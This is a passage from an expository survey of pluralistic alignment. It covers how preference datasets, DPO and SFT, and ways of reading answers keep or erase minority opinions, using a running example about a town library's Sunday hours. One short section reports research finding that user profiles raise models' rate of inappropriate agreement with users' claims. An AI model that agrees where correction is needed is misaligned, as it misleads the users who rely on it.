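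Wu and Bodhwani avoid part of the dispute by separating three things a model might do with disagreement. It can represent a range of views (Overton pluralism), which on the library question would mean one reply that explains the case for each of the three answers. It can follow a view the user requests (steerable pluralism), such as by arguing for closing on Sundays when asked. It can also reproduce the shares (distributional pluralism), which is what a simulated survey needs, since 1,000 balanced summaries would not show how opinion in the town is divided.

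Each behaviour needs its own test. For a range of views, Wu and Bodhwani propose coverage, the fraction of people's views that the model includes, and validity, the fraction of the model's views that people hold. If the assistant mentions A, B and "only in winter", which no resident suggested, coverage and validity are both two thirds. For a requested view, the test is whether the reply moves towards what that group or person actually thinks, because a model can change its answer a lot and only become more stereotyped. Matching the shares can help, but it doesn't guarantee success on either test. Before training on SubPOP, Llama-2-7B's predictions hardly followed the education level in the prompt. Afterwards, groups with similar education received similar predictions, much as in the human data, even though four of the six education groups were new to the model.

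The dispute is also about views that a developer doesn't want a model to repeat. A model that matched Kenyan respondents' answers on wife-beating, for example, would sometimes defend domestic violence.

One reply is that developers need not use the survey's shares as the target. The KL loss accepts any set of shares, and with enough training the model approaches whatever the developer enters. The developer of a tool for public debate might use 40/30/30 for the library question so that users see the case against Sunday opening more often. The developer of an assistant might use 100% for the answer that wife-beating is never justifiable. This choice is at least explicit. A developer who runs DPO at a beta of 0.1 also replaces 60/30/10 with another target, 99.9% A, but may not know it.

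Setting target shares by choice again raises the question of who should set them. Wu and Bodhwani argue that estimating how common a view is, giving every view equal visibility and protecting the worst-served group are different aims that need different weights. They also argue that developers should say whether they are estimating the human distribution or deliberately changing it. This matters most when other people use the output as data, for instance in a study of attitudes to domestic violence.

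It is sensible to keep the two uses apart. Suh and colleagues trained small add-on weights and left the original model unchanged, so a developer can turn the survey behaviour on for a simulation and leave it off for everyone else. This would also protect ordinary users from any loss of factual accuracy, such as the one Jo found. Suh and colleagues propose using the simulation to test questionnaires and decide which groups to sample more heavily, with people still answering the final survey. Wu and colleagues warn that a model's estimates should not replace surveys or consultation with affected communities, especially in decisions about policy or health. In the library town, the model could help the council word the question and see that it needs a larger sample of young residents, but the council would still have to survey them.

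## Pairs built for each person

Group shares don't show which person gave which answer. Two recent datasets keep this information by building preference pairs separately for each person. In PLURAL, a language model writes the pairs from a person's survey answers, while in Community Alignment, people read several responses and choose one.

### From a survey answer to a conversation

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from the joint records of the World Values Survey and its European sister survey. They sorted the questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 groups about how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They left out questions about the state of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as attending religious services.

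A language model then generates pairs for each person and question group in two stages. In the first, it receives the person's demographic details, the survey questions and the person's answers, and writes five scenarios. Each has a question the person might ask an AI, a short preferred response that follows the survey answer and a short dispreferred response that contradicts it. In the second stage, the model expands each response into a full reply from a prompt containing only the scenario's question and the position to defend.

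One pair was built for a Brazilian woman in her fifties. The survey asks whether people have joined an unofficial strike, might do so or never would. In the scenario, a factory worker describes two accidents in a month and asks whether to join coworkers in an unofficial strike for better safety. The preferred reply advises against it, because the worker could lose their job, and recommends reporting the hazards through official channels. The dispreferred reply argues that workers have more power when they act together and that continuing to work in such conditions is more dangerous than striking.

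The released data covers 100 people in each of 20 countries. Agarwal and colleagues selected these people to match their country's mix of sex, age and education. They report a total of about 500,000 pairs, although five pairs per person for each of 41 question groups would give 410,000 pairs across the 2,000 people.

### What the generating model can add

The first-stage prompt tells the model to take sides and argue strongly, so mild and firm opinions can produce equally forceful replies. If residents of the library town had rated Sunday opening from 1 to 10, the model might argue passionately for it on behalf of both a resident who answered 7 and one who answered 10. The pairs would then reduce the survey's range of views to two opposing camps.

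The model also has to invent reasons. A survey may record that someone would never join an unofficial strike, but fear of dismissal, respect for the law or distrust of the organisers could each explain that answer. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from its dataset, Re3Culture, which contains value questionnaires and written judgments from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Two participants agreed that media companies should be responsible for spreading misinformation, but one cared most about accuracy and the other about public order. A generated reply that gives the wrong reason still matches the survey answer, and training teaches the model that reason along with the opinion.

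A general answer may also fail to predict what a person wants in a particular situation. Yao, Hwang and colleagues compared participants' answers to a general questionnaire with the values they ranked highest in concrete situations. The answers correctly predicted the order of a pair of values about 53% of the time, while guessing would get 50%. Many of PLURAL's survey questions are more specific, so its scenarios may be more accurate than this suggests. Still, someone who answered that they would "never" join an unofficial strike might reconsider after two accidents in a month.

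The generating model also selects the opinion for the rejected response, because the survey doesn't rank the answers a person didn't choose. If the model always selects the opinion that contrasts most with the person's own, a middle answer such as "one Sunday a month" is never used in a rejected response.

Other errors are easier to spot. The preferred reply about the strike refers to "the position you've shared", although the worker hasn't shared one. The phrase probably comes from the second-stage prompt, which gives the model a position to maintain. Agarwal and colleagues also found Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in one set in Japan, where marijuana is illegal.

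### How much of the survey survives

Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand and judged that 98% followed the person's answers. With one error in 50, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89.4% of the time when it used the survey answers and 78.0% when it used the generated text, compared with 20% for random guessing.

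For minority opinion, the more relevant check is how much people within a country differ from one another. Agarwal and colleagues measured the distance between every two people from the same country, once in the survey and once in the generated text. They divided the distances in each dataset by that dataset's average, and the two sets then differed by only 0.051, or about 5% of the average distance. Because of that division, the result would have been the same if the generating model had halved every difference between people. The check also doesn't show whether the people with unusual survey answers are the ones with unusual pairs.

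They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries, using DPO with beta at 0.1. A judge model scored the copies' responses to 900 dilemmas on nine cultural dimensions, such as how much a society rewards performance. The average distance from a country's real scores was lower than the original model's by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). In a test with about 5,000 Indian pairs, pairs based on the survey reduced the error by 18.1%, while pairs based on invented personas reduced it by 7.0%. The survey answers therefore add information that the generating model doesn't supply.

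People in India, Brazil and Japan also compared responses from the trained models and the original one, and judged the trained model's response more typical of their country's values 66% of the time. But both tests measure how closely a model matches the country's average or mainstream view, so a model could do well without expressing a minority opinion.

Training seems to remove much of the difference between countries. The five DPO models differed from one another only 18% as much as the five countries do. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies kept 23% of the difference after one pass through the data and 30% after two. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure how much of the disagreement within its own country each model kept.

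### Opinions missing from the candidates

Asking people to choose between responses removes the need to guess their reasons or invent their preferences. But they can only choose from the responses they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that the usual way of producing candidate responses leaves out many common views.

They looked at two dimensions of values that researchers had derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. When someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, for example, one reply might appeal to their faith and another might say that healing takes time. The second dimension runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression.

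Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses to each of 60 everyday prompts from each of 21 models. On average, 15% of these sets of four included a response expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Asking the models to write all four responses together and make them "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Raising the temperature did not consistently help, since it varies the wording more than the values.

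In the library town, omitting a candidate from some sets changes the recorded choices. Suppose A and B are in every set, C is in only 15% of them, and residents who want C choose B when C is missing. The recorded choices are then 60% A, 38.5% B and 1.5% C, and supervised fine-tuning on them teaches the model those shares. If C is in 60% of the sets, the recorded choices are 60% A, 34% B and 6% C.

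DPO is less sensitive to this in theory, because C's odds come only from the sets that include C. With beta at 1 and a reference model that gives each option equal probability, DPO ends at about 55/35/10 even when C appears in 15% of the sets. But this result requires many people to answer the same question with different candidates. If each question has only one set, 85% of the questions have no pair with C.

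Zhang and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations between people and language models, to test the effect on training. For each value, a judge model (GPT-4o) marked as chosen the response that best expressed it. The table shows how often the judge rated a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with SFT and DPO as expressing the value better than the original model. A result of 50% means no change.

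| Value | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, varied sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

One model that deliberately varied its responses was more useful than 21 models that didn't. The experiment doesn't show that a model can keep several views in proportion, because each run trained towards a single value. All but one of the DPO runs used a beta of 0.05. In the other run, the larger, 70-billion-parameter model started counting or repeating itself until Zhang and colleagues raised beta to 0.2.

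The Community Alignment dataset was built with varied sampling and contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Most earlier datasets can't show how people divide over the same responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that PRISM, for instance, has only one participant per conversation. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. Ten annotators are enough to reveal a large disagreement, but a group that small can easily miss a preference held by only 10% of the population.

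### What pooling does to individual choices

Community Alignment records who made each choice, but developers can still leave that information out of training. Suppose each resident chooses among three replies about the library, and the developer pairs the chosen reply with each of the other two. For every 100 residents, "A over B" appears 60 times and "B over A" 30 times. These odds are the same as under proportional drawing, so DPO again gives A a probability of 99.9% when beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives the replies equal probability. Collecting the pairs from individuals doesn't change the result if the prompt contains no information about them.

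Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a more general result about reward models and hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, or average win rate. Their example is a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from wealthy families. These users rarely want to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less, even to the students who need it.

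Keeping every annotator's label in the training data doesn't solve this. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gap between reward models' scores for two responses was about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the models were trained on all the labels.

Describing the person in the prompt can help preserve minority views, because pairs from people with different descriptions no longer share the same prompt. How well this works depends on how much the description reveals. In the library town, 44% of residents under 35 choose A, 30% choose B and 26% choose C. If the prompt gives only their age, DPO with beta at 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three options equal probability still produces a model that answers A 97% of the time and C 0.5% of the time for this group.

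A more informative description could preserve C, "never". Suppose 8% of the town works weekends, 75% of these people answer "never", and the prompt mentions their weekend work. At the same beta, the model answers "never" for nearly all of them and "every Sunday" for nearly everyone else. Across the town, about 92% of its answers are "every Sunday", 0% are "one Sunday a month", and 8% are "never". The model still gives "never" because it is the most common answer in a group the prompt can describe, but it loses "one Sunday a month" because that isn't the most common answer in any such group. SFT on the same individual answers would aim to match the shares within each group.

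PLURAL often puts personal details in the question itself. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 pairs and found such details in 78% of them. Each question also belongs to one person, so its preferred reply is never the rejected reply in another pair. If a model learned each question separately, it would become certain of each answer. In practice, what it learns from one question also affects its answers to similar ones. So if two people's questions are similar and reveal little about them, but their answers are opposed, training on one person's answer still makes the other's less likely.

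Another option is to learn the person's preferences from their choices. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes LoRe, a method that learns a few shared reward functions and gives each annotator their own weights for combining them. Community Alignment suits LoRe better than PRISM because its median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

Giving an assistant a description of the user can make it more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models and found that a user profile placed just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. They counted agreement as inappropriate when the user's claim needed correcting or qualifying. They did not train these models on preference pairs built for each person, so the effect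 of such training could be larger or smaller.

### Why people choose a response

A person's choice between responses shows their opinion only if that opinion decided the choice. Yao, Hwang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify the reasons people gave in their written feedback on 775 PRISM conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% factual content and 17.4% good writing. People could give more than one reason.

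These are stated reasons, and people may favour a reply that shares their values without saying so. PRISM's candidate replies also came from ordinary sampling, which often leaves people with no real choice of values. But this lack of choice can't be the whole explanation, because people mentioned values in only 10.4% of the feedback even for the quarter of conversations in which the replies' values differed most.

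If most choices depend on something other than opinion, the recorded shares can be far from the town's opinions. Suppose 11% of residents choose the reply that matches their opinion and the rest choose the best-written one, which is equally often A, B or C. The choices then divide about 36/33/31. "Never" appears three times as popular as it is, and the error can't be detected from the preference pairs. If the replies in favour of "every Sunday" were usually better written, the error would go the other way.

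Before collecting the dataset, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey with a similar ambiguity. They offered 15,000 people three replies expressing different values and a default reply from Llama 3.3 70B. People chose the default 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. These respondents may have shared its values or found it more useful. Flattery is a less likely explanation for the choices in the Community Alignment dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the chosen response was more agreeable than the alternative in 15.8% of its pairs and less agreeable in 14.3%.

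Community Alignment could help show how often people choose a reply based on their opinion, because annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. Classifying those explanations would show whether people mention values more often when the candidate replies really differ. For a question like the library's hours, it would be simpler to ask people for both their opinion and their preferred reply, and to treat the reply as evidence of their opinion only when the two agree.

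## Measuring whether minority opinion survived

How much minority opinion a model appears to have kept depends on how researchers obtain its answers. They commonly use four methods, which can give opposite results for the same model.

### Four ways to read a model's opinions

Option probabilities, which Skobelev and colleagues used, are the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. They have no sampling error, but reading them requires access to the model's scores. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation* that many providers return scores for only the most likely tokens (OpenAI returns 20), so a rare answer may be missing.

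Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. It works with any model, but rare answers take many draws to measure. According to *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025), an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7. This is partly because the low temperature cuts the option's probability to about 4% if there is only one alternative. At a temperature of 1, the chance of missing it is 59%. Estimating a 10% share to within three percentage points takes about 400 draws.

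Greedy decoding always takes the most likely answer. It is cheap and reproducible, and it suits tests that count exact matches.

The fourth method is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight variants of these methods on ten models and four political surveys, generating 32 million responses. Stated percentages consistently came closest to group distributions, while making the model pick one valid option generally predicted individuals best. As with Evi-DA, though, a model can state a minority's share correctly and still never give the minority's answer.

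The table shows the results the other three methods would give for a model that has learned the town's 60/30/10 split exactly, if every simulated resident has the same prompt.

| Method | Shares found (A/B/C) | Dispersion retention | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | 60/30/10 | 1 | 1 |
| Many samples at temperature 1 | 60/30/10 | 1 | 1 |
| Many samples at temperature 0.7 | 69/26/5 | 0.87 | 1.2 |
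| Greedy decoding | 100/0/0 | 0 | 2.2 |

Greedy decoding gives the same result for a perfectly calibrated model as for one that DPO has driven to 99.9% A, so both look fully collapsed. Giving each resident a different prompt helps only if it changes the most likely answer, and in the town, adding age to the prompt doesn't.

### Two findings about supervised fine-tuning

This difference explains much of an apparent conflict between two studies. Skobelev and colleagues found that SFT on survey answers brings a model's diversity to the human level, while Ziaei found that it slightly reduces the spread of answers. Both studies used the World Values Survey and Qwen 3.5 models, but they differed in almost everything else.

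| | Skobelev and colleagues | Ziaei |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
| How they read answers | Option probabilities | Greedy decoding |
| Prompt | One per demographic group | About 60 words per respondent |
| Test questions | Also used in training | New to the model |
| Training examples | Up to 1.5 million | 100,000 |
| Measure | Collision ratio within a group | Dispersion retention within a country |
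| Result of SFT | 2.02 to 1.01 | 0.73 to 0.68 |

The amount of data is probably not the reason, because Skobelev and colleagues' median ratios were within 10% of the human level after roughly 3,000 examples. How the answers are read matters more. Ziaei's figure measures how much the top answer varies across descriptions, while the collision ratio measures how the model divides its probability within a single prompt.

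Dispersion retention and the collision ratio within each prompt can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model initially gives 98% probability to one answer for every resident, but irrelevant details in the descriptions determine which answer, so that 60% of residents get A, 30% get B and 10% get C. Under greedy decoding, its dispersion retention is a perfect 1, although its collision ratio is 2.1. After SFT, the model gives every resident a 60% probability of A, 30% of B and 10% of C. The collision ratio improves to 1, but dispersion retention falls to 0 because greedy decoding now picks A for every resident.

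Ziaei's results for single questions also make the reduction look less worrying. SFT increased the spread of answers on three of the six test questions: confidence in the government, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether wife-beating is justifiable. The largest change was on confidence in religious institutions, where retention fell from 1.17 to 0.73. Before SFT, the model's answers to that question were more spread out than people's, so part of the drop removed excess spread. Across the other five questions, average retention rose by about 0.03.

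Ziaei's temperature test covered only the two models trained with DPO, so the SFT model's probabilities remain unknown. If the SFT model had learned roughly the town's shares, sampling at a temperature of 1 would change about 40% of its answers, compared with 7.1% for the DPO version of the same model. Reading its option probabilities would show whether it learned those shares, without any new training. It would also show whether calibration carries over to new questions, which Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiment did not test.

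### The average answer and the full distribution

Ziaei also argues on theoretical grounds that the model's answers must be less spread out than people's. In this argument, when a description doesn't fully determine a person's answer, a model trained with cross-entropy (the loss used in SFT) converges to the average answer for that description, and averages vary less than individual answers.

Squared error is lowest at the average, which for the town is 1.5, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the full shares. A model that represented the average by answering A and B half the time each would have infinite cross-entropy, because it would give zero probability to an answer that 10% of people chose.

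After successful SFT, a model that samples from its probabilities therefore keeps the disagreement within each group. The argument applies only when a researcher reduces those probabilities to a single prediction.

Even then, greedy decoding selects the most common answer rather than the average, so the limit on spread for a predictor of averages does not apply. Suppose that half of a population splits 51/49 between the two ends of a three-point scale and the other half splits 49/51. The group averages are almost identical, so predicting them retains only 2% of the spread. Predicting each group's most common answer puts half of the people at each end and retains all of the spread. This may be why Ziaei's DPO-trained Tulu model has about twice the spread of a predictor of averages for Western countries. High spread under greedy decoding therefore does not prove that a model has kept the disagreement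 within groups.

### Describing shares without sampling from them

Sampling is the natural alternative to greedy decoding, but it works only if the model's probabilities are reasonable. Jang, Kim and Lee (July 2026) showed in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that ordinary chat models often have unreasonable probabilities.

The first tasks stated the target distribution in the prompt. When told to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls, but it correctly gave 70/30 when asked to describe the distribution. Across five such tasks, each of eight ways of asking for one answer at a time missed the target by an average total variation distance (the fraction of answers that would have to change) of at least 0.43. Asking for percentages, or for a list of example answers in one reply, reduced this to 0.03.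 On some targets, the model's top answer was more than a million times as likely as the next. Recovering a 70/30 split from such odds would require a temperature of about 17, but the provider's maximum is 2.

Jang and colleagues put 100 questions from OpinionQA to GPT-4o, using 100 personas described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had a distance of 0.46 from the real survey. Asking once for the population's percentages, without personas, gave a distance of 0.22. Copying the personas from actual respondents to each question didn't help (0.48). In a smaller test with 50 repeated calls, 57% of persona-question combinations gave the same answer every time.

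The problem with that last figure is that six characteristics fit many people who disagree with one another, and the model gives all of them the same opinion. The repetition is not a fault in itself, since a real person asked 50 times would mostly repeat their answer too. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) also found that when Llama-3.3-70B chose flight destinations, single choices were degenerate at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1, while one request for percentages gave a varied distribution. When Ziaei told GPT-4o to answer as one randomly drawn member of the population rather than give the most typical answer, dispersion retention rose only from 0.61 to 0.68.

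The fault grows during post-training. In OLMo 2, an open model with a public copy from each stage, Jang and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.24 before post-training, 0.32 after general SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. But the word "cannot" in their title is too strong. Skobelev and colleagues also started from instruction-tuned models, and they brought the option probabilities close to the human shares by training on survey answers.

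For studies that need a separate answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues propose Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, which randomly varies the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, giving 36 combinations. This lowered the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. Almost any added variety would improve on a collapsed baseline, so they also checked whether the new answers made sense. The gap between Democratic and Republican personas followed the real gap more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. The method therefore recovers some real disagreement, but asking for percentages is still much more accurate when only the group's shares matter.

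### The order of the options

Shuffling the options changes a model's answers, which helps this remedy but complicates measurement. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first reported such effects in 2023. In a later, larger version of their study, they asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, and all the models favoured particular positions or letters, especially "A". When they averaged the answers over all possible orders, models without instruction tuning gave every option nearly the same probability, whatever the question. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census results than to equal probabilities on only six of the 25 questions.

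Later work suggests that larger models are more stable, at least with some methods. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options and replaced letters with full text, then measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the model had to write out one valid option, agreement was 0.18 for models with one to three billion parameters and 0.74 for those with 32 to 70 billion. Reading first-token probabilities gave only 0.27, even for the largest models. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) still found systematic order effects in every model it tested on four-option OpinionQA questions. According to *GYROval* (2026), neither telling a model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason first removes order bias. Shuffling is therefore the only workable remedy for models that return only text.

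A moderate bias toward the option listed first can make a minority look much larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a model has learned a split of 60% "every Sunday", 30% for a middle option and 10% "never", but being listed first doubles an option's odds. "Never" then gets 6% when "every Sunday" is listed first and 18% when "never" is. If each option is listed first equally often, the average split is about 59/31/11.

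Averaging can also hide the fact that a model has no opinions. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over all orders gives each of the three options an equal share, so "never" appears to be well represented. Researchers therefore need to check the results for each order as well as the average.

### Opinions that go together

A model can match the shares on every question and still lose a minority that holds several opinions together. Suppose that 10% of the town wants the library closed on Sundays, and only those same people want its budget cut. Among 1,000 residents, 100 hold both opinions. If a program draws each answer separately from the correct shares, only about ten of 1,000 simulated residents will hold both, so the simulation nearly eliminates a faction that might organise a campaign.

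*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, January 2026) looked for this kind of failure by comparing two ways of making the small model Phi-3 represent ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One was a persona in the prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions fine-tuned on posts from Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions. The researchers asked 193 questions from the World Values Survey and drew 500 answers to each.

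The fine-tuned versions came closer to the survey's shares than the persona prompts did for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompting did better when Williams and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of questions was correlated and compared the pattern with the human one. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, persona prompting scored 0.158 and fine-tuning 0.090, while two random halves of the human data scored 0.999 against each other. Both methods missed nearly all of the structure, which matters much more than the difference between them. Fine-tuning was slightly better at matching the size of the correlations.

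The correlations compare the average answers of ten groups, so they show whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, but not whether the same person holds both opinions. OpinionGPT learned from Reddit posts, so its result is also weak evidence about models trained on survey shares. Williams and colleagues suggest testing individuals by having the model answer a whole questionnaire with its earlier answers in the prompt. Comparing those answers with people's would require individual survey records.

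### The smallest useful set of measurements

The essential figure is the model's share for each minority answer divided by the group's share for that answer. An overall distance can't replace it. A model that answers 70/30/0 and one that answers 34/42/24 both have a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.23 from the town, but only the first has lost an opinion.

Researchers should calculate this ratio from option probabilities, or from several hundred samples at temperature 1, with the options in several orders. They need to calculate it before and after survey training, since general post-training may already have removed the answer. They also need to calculate it separately for each group or country, because a good average can hide a collapse as severe as the one Ziaei found for Nigeria.

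Repeating the count on the finished output, with the application's own prompts and settings, shows where minority opinion was lost. If "never" has a probability of 10% but doesn't appear in the output, the settings removed it, and sampling at a temperature of 1 would bring it back. If its probability is already near zero, the settings did not cause the loss. A program may still be able to draw answers from the percentages the model states, if those are accurate.

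Accuracy on individuals doesn't belong among these measures because it can improve while the match to the population gets worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in tests of eleven models on four tasks, reported in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*. They also found that simulating more people didn't correct systematic errors, and that the match levelled off at around 50 to 100 people.

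An evaluation of simulated individuals should also count how many hold two minority opinions at once. For the library and its budget, the count should be about 100 in every 1,000.
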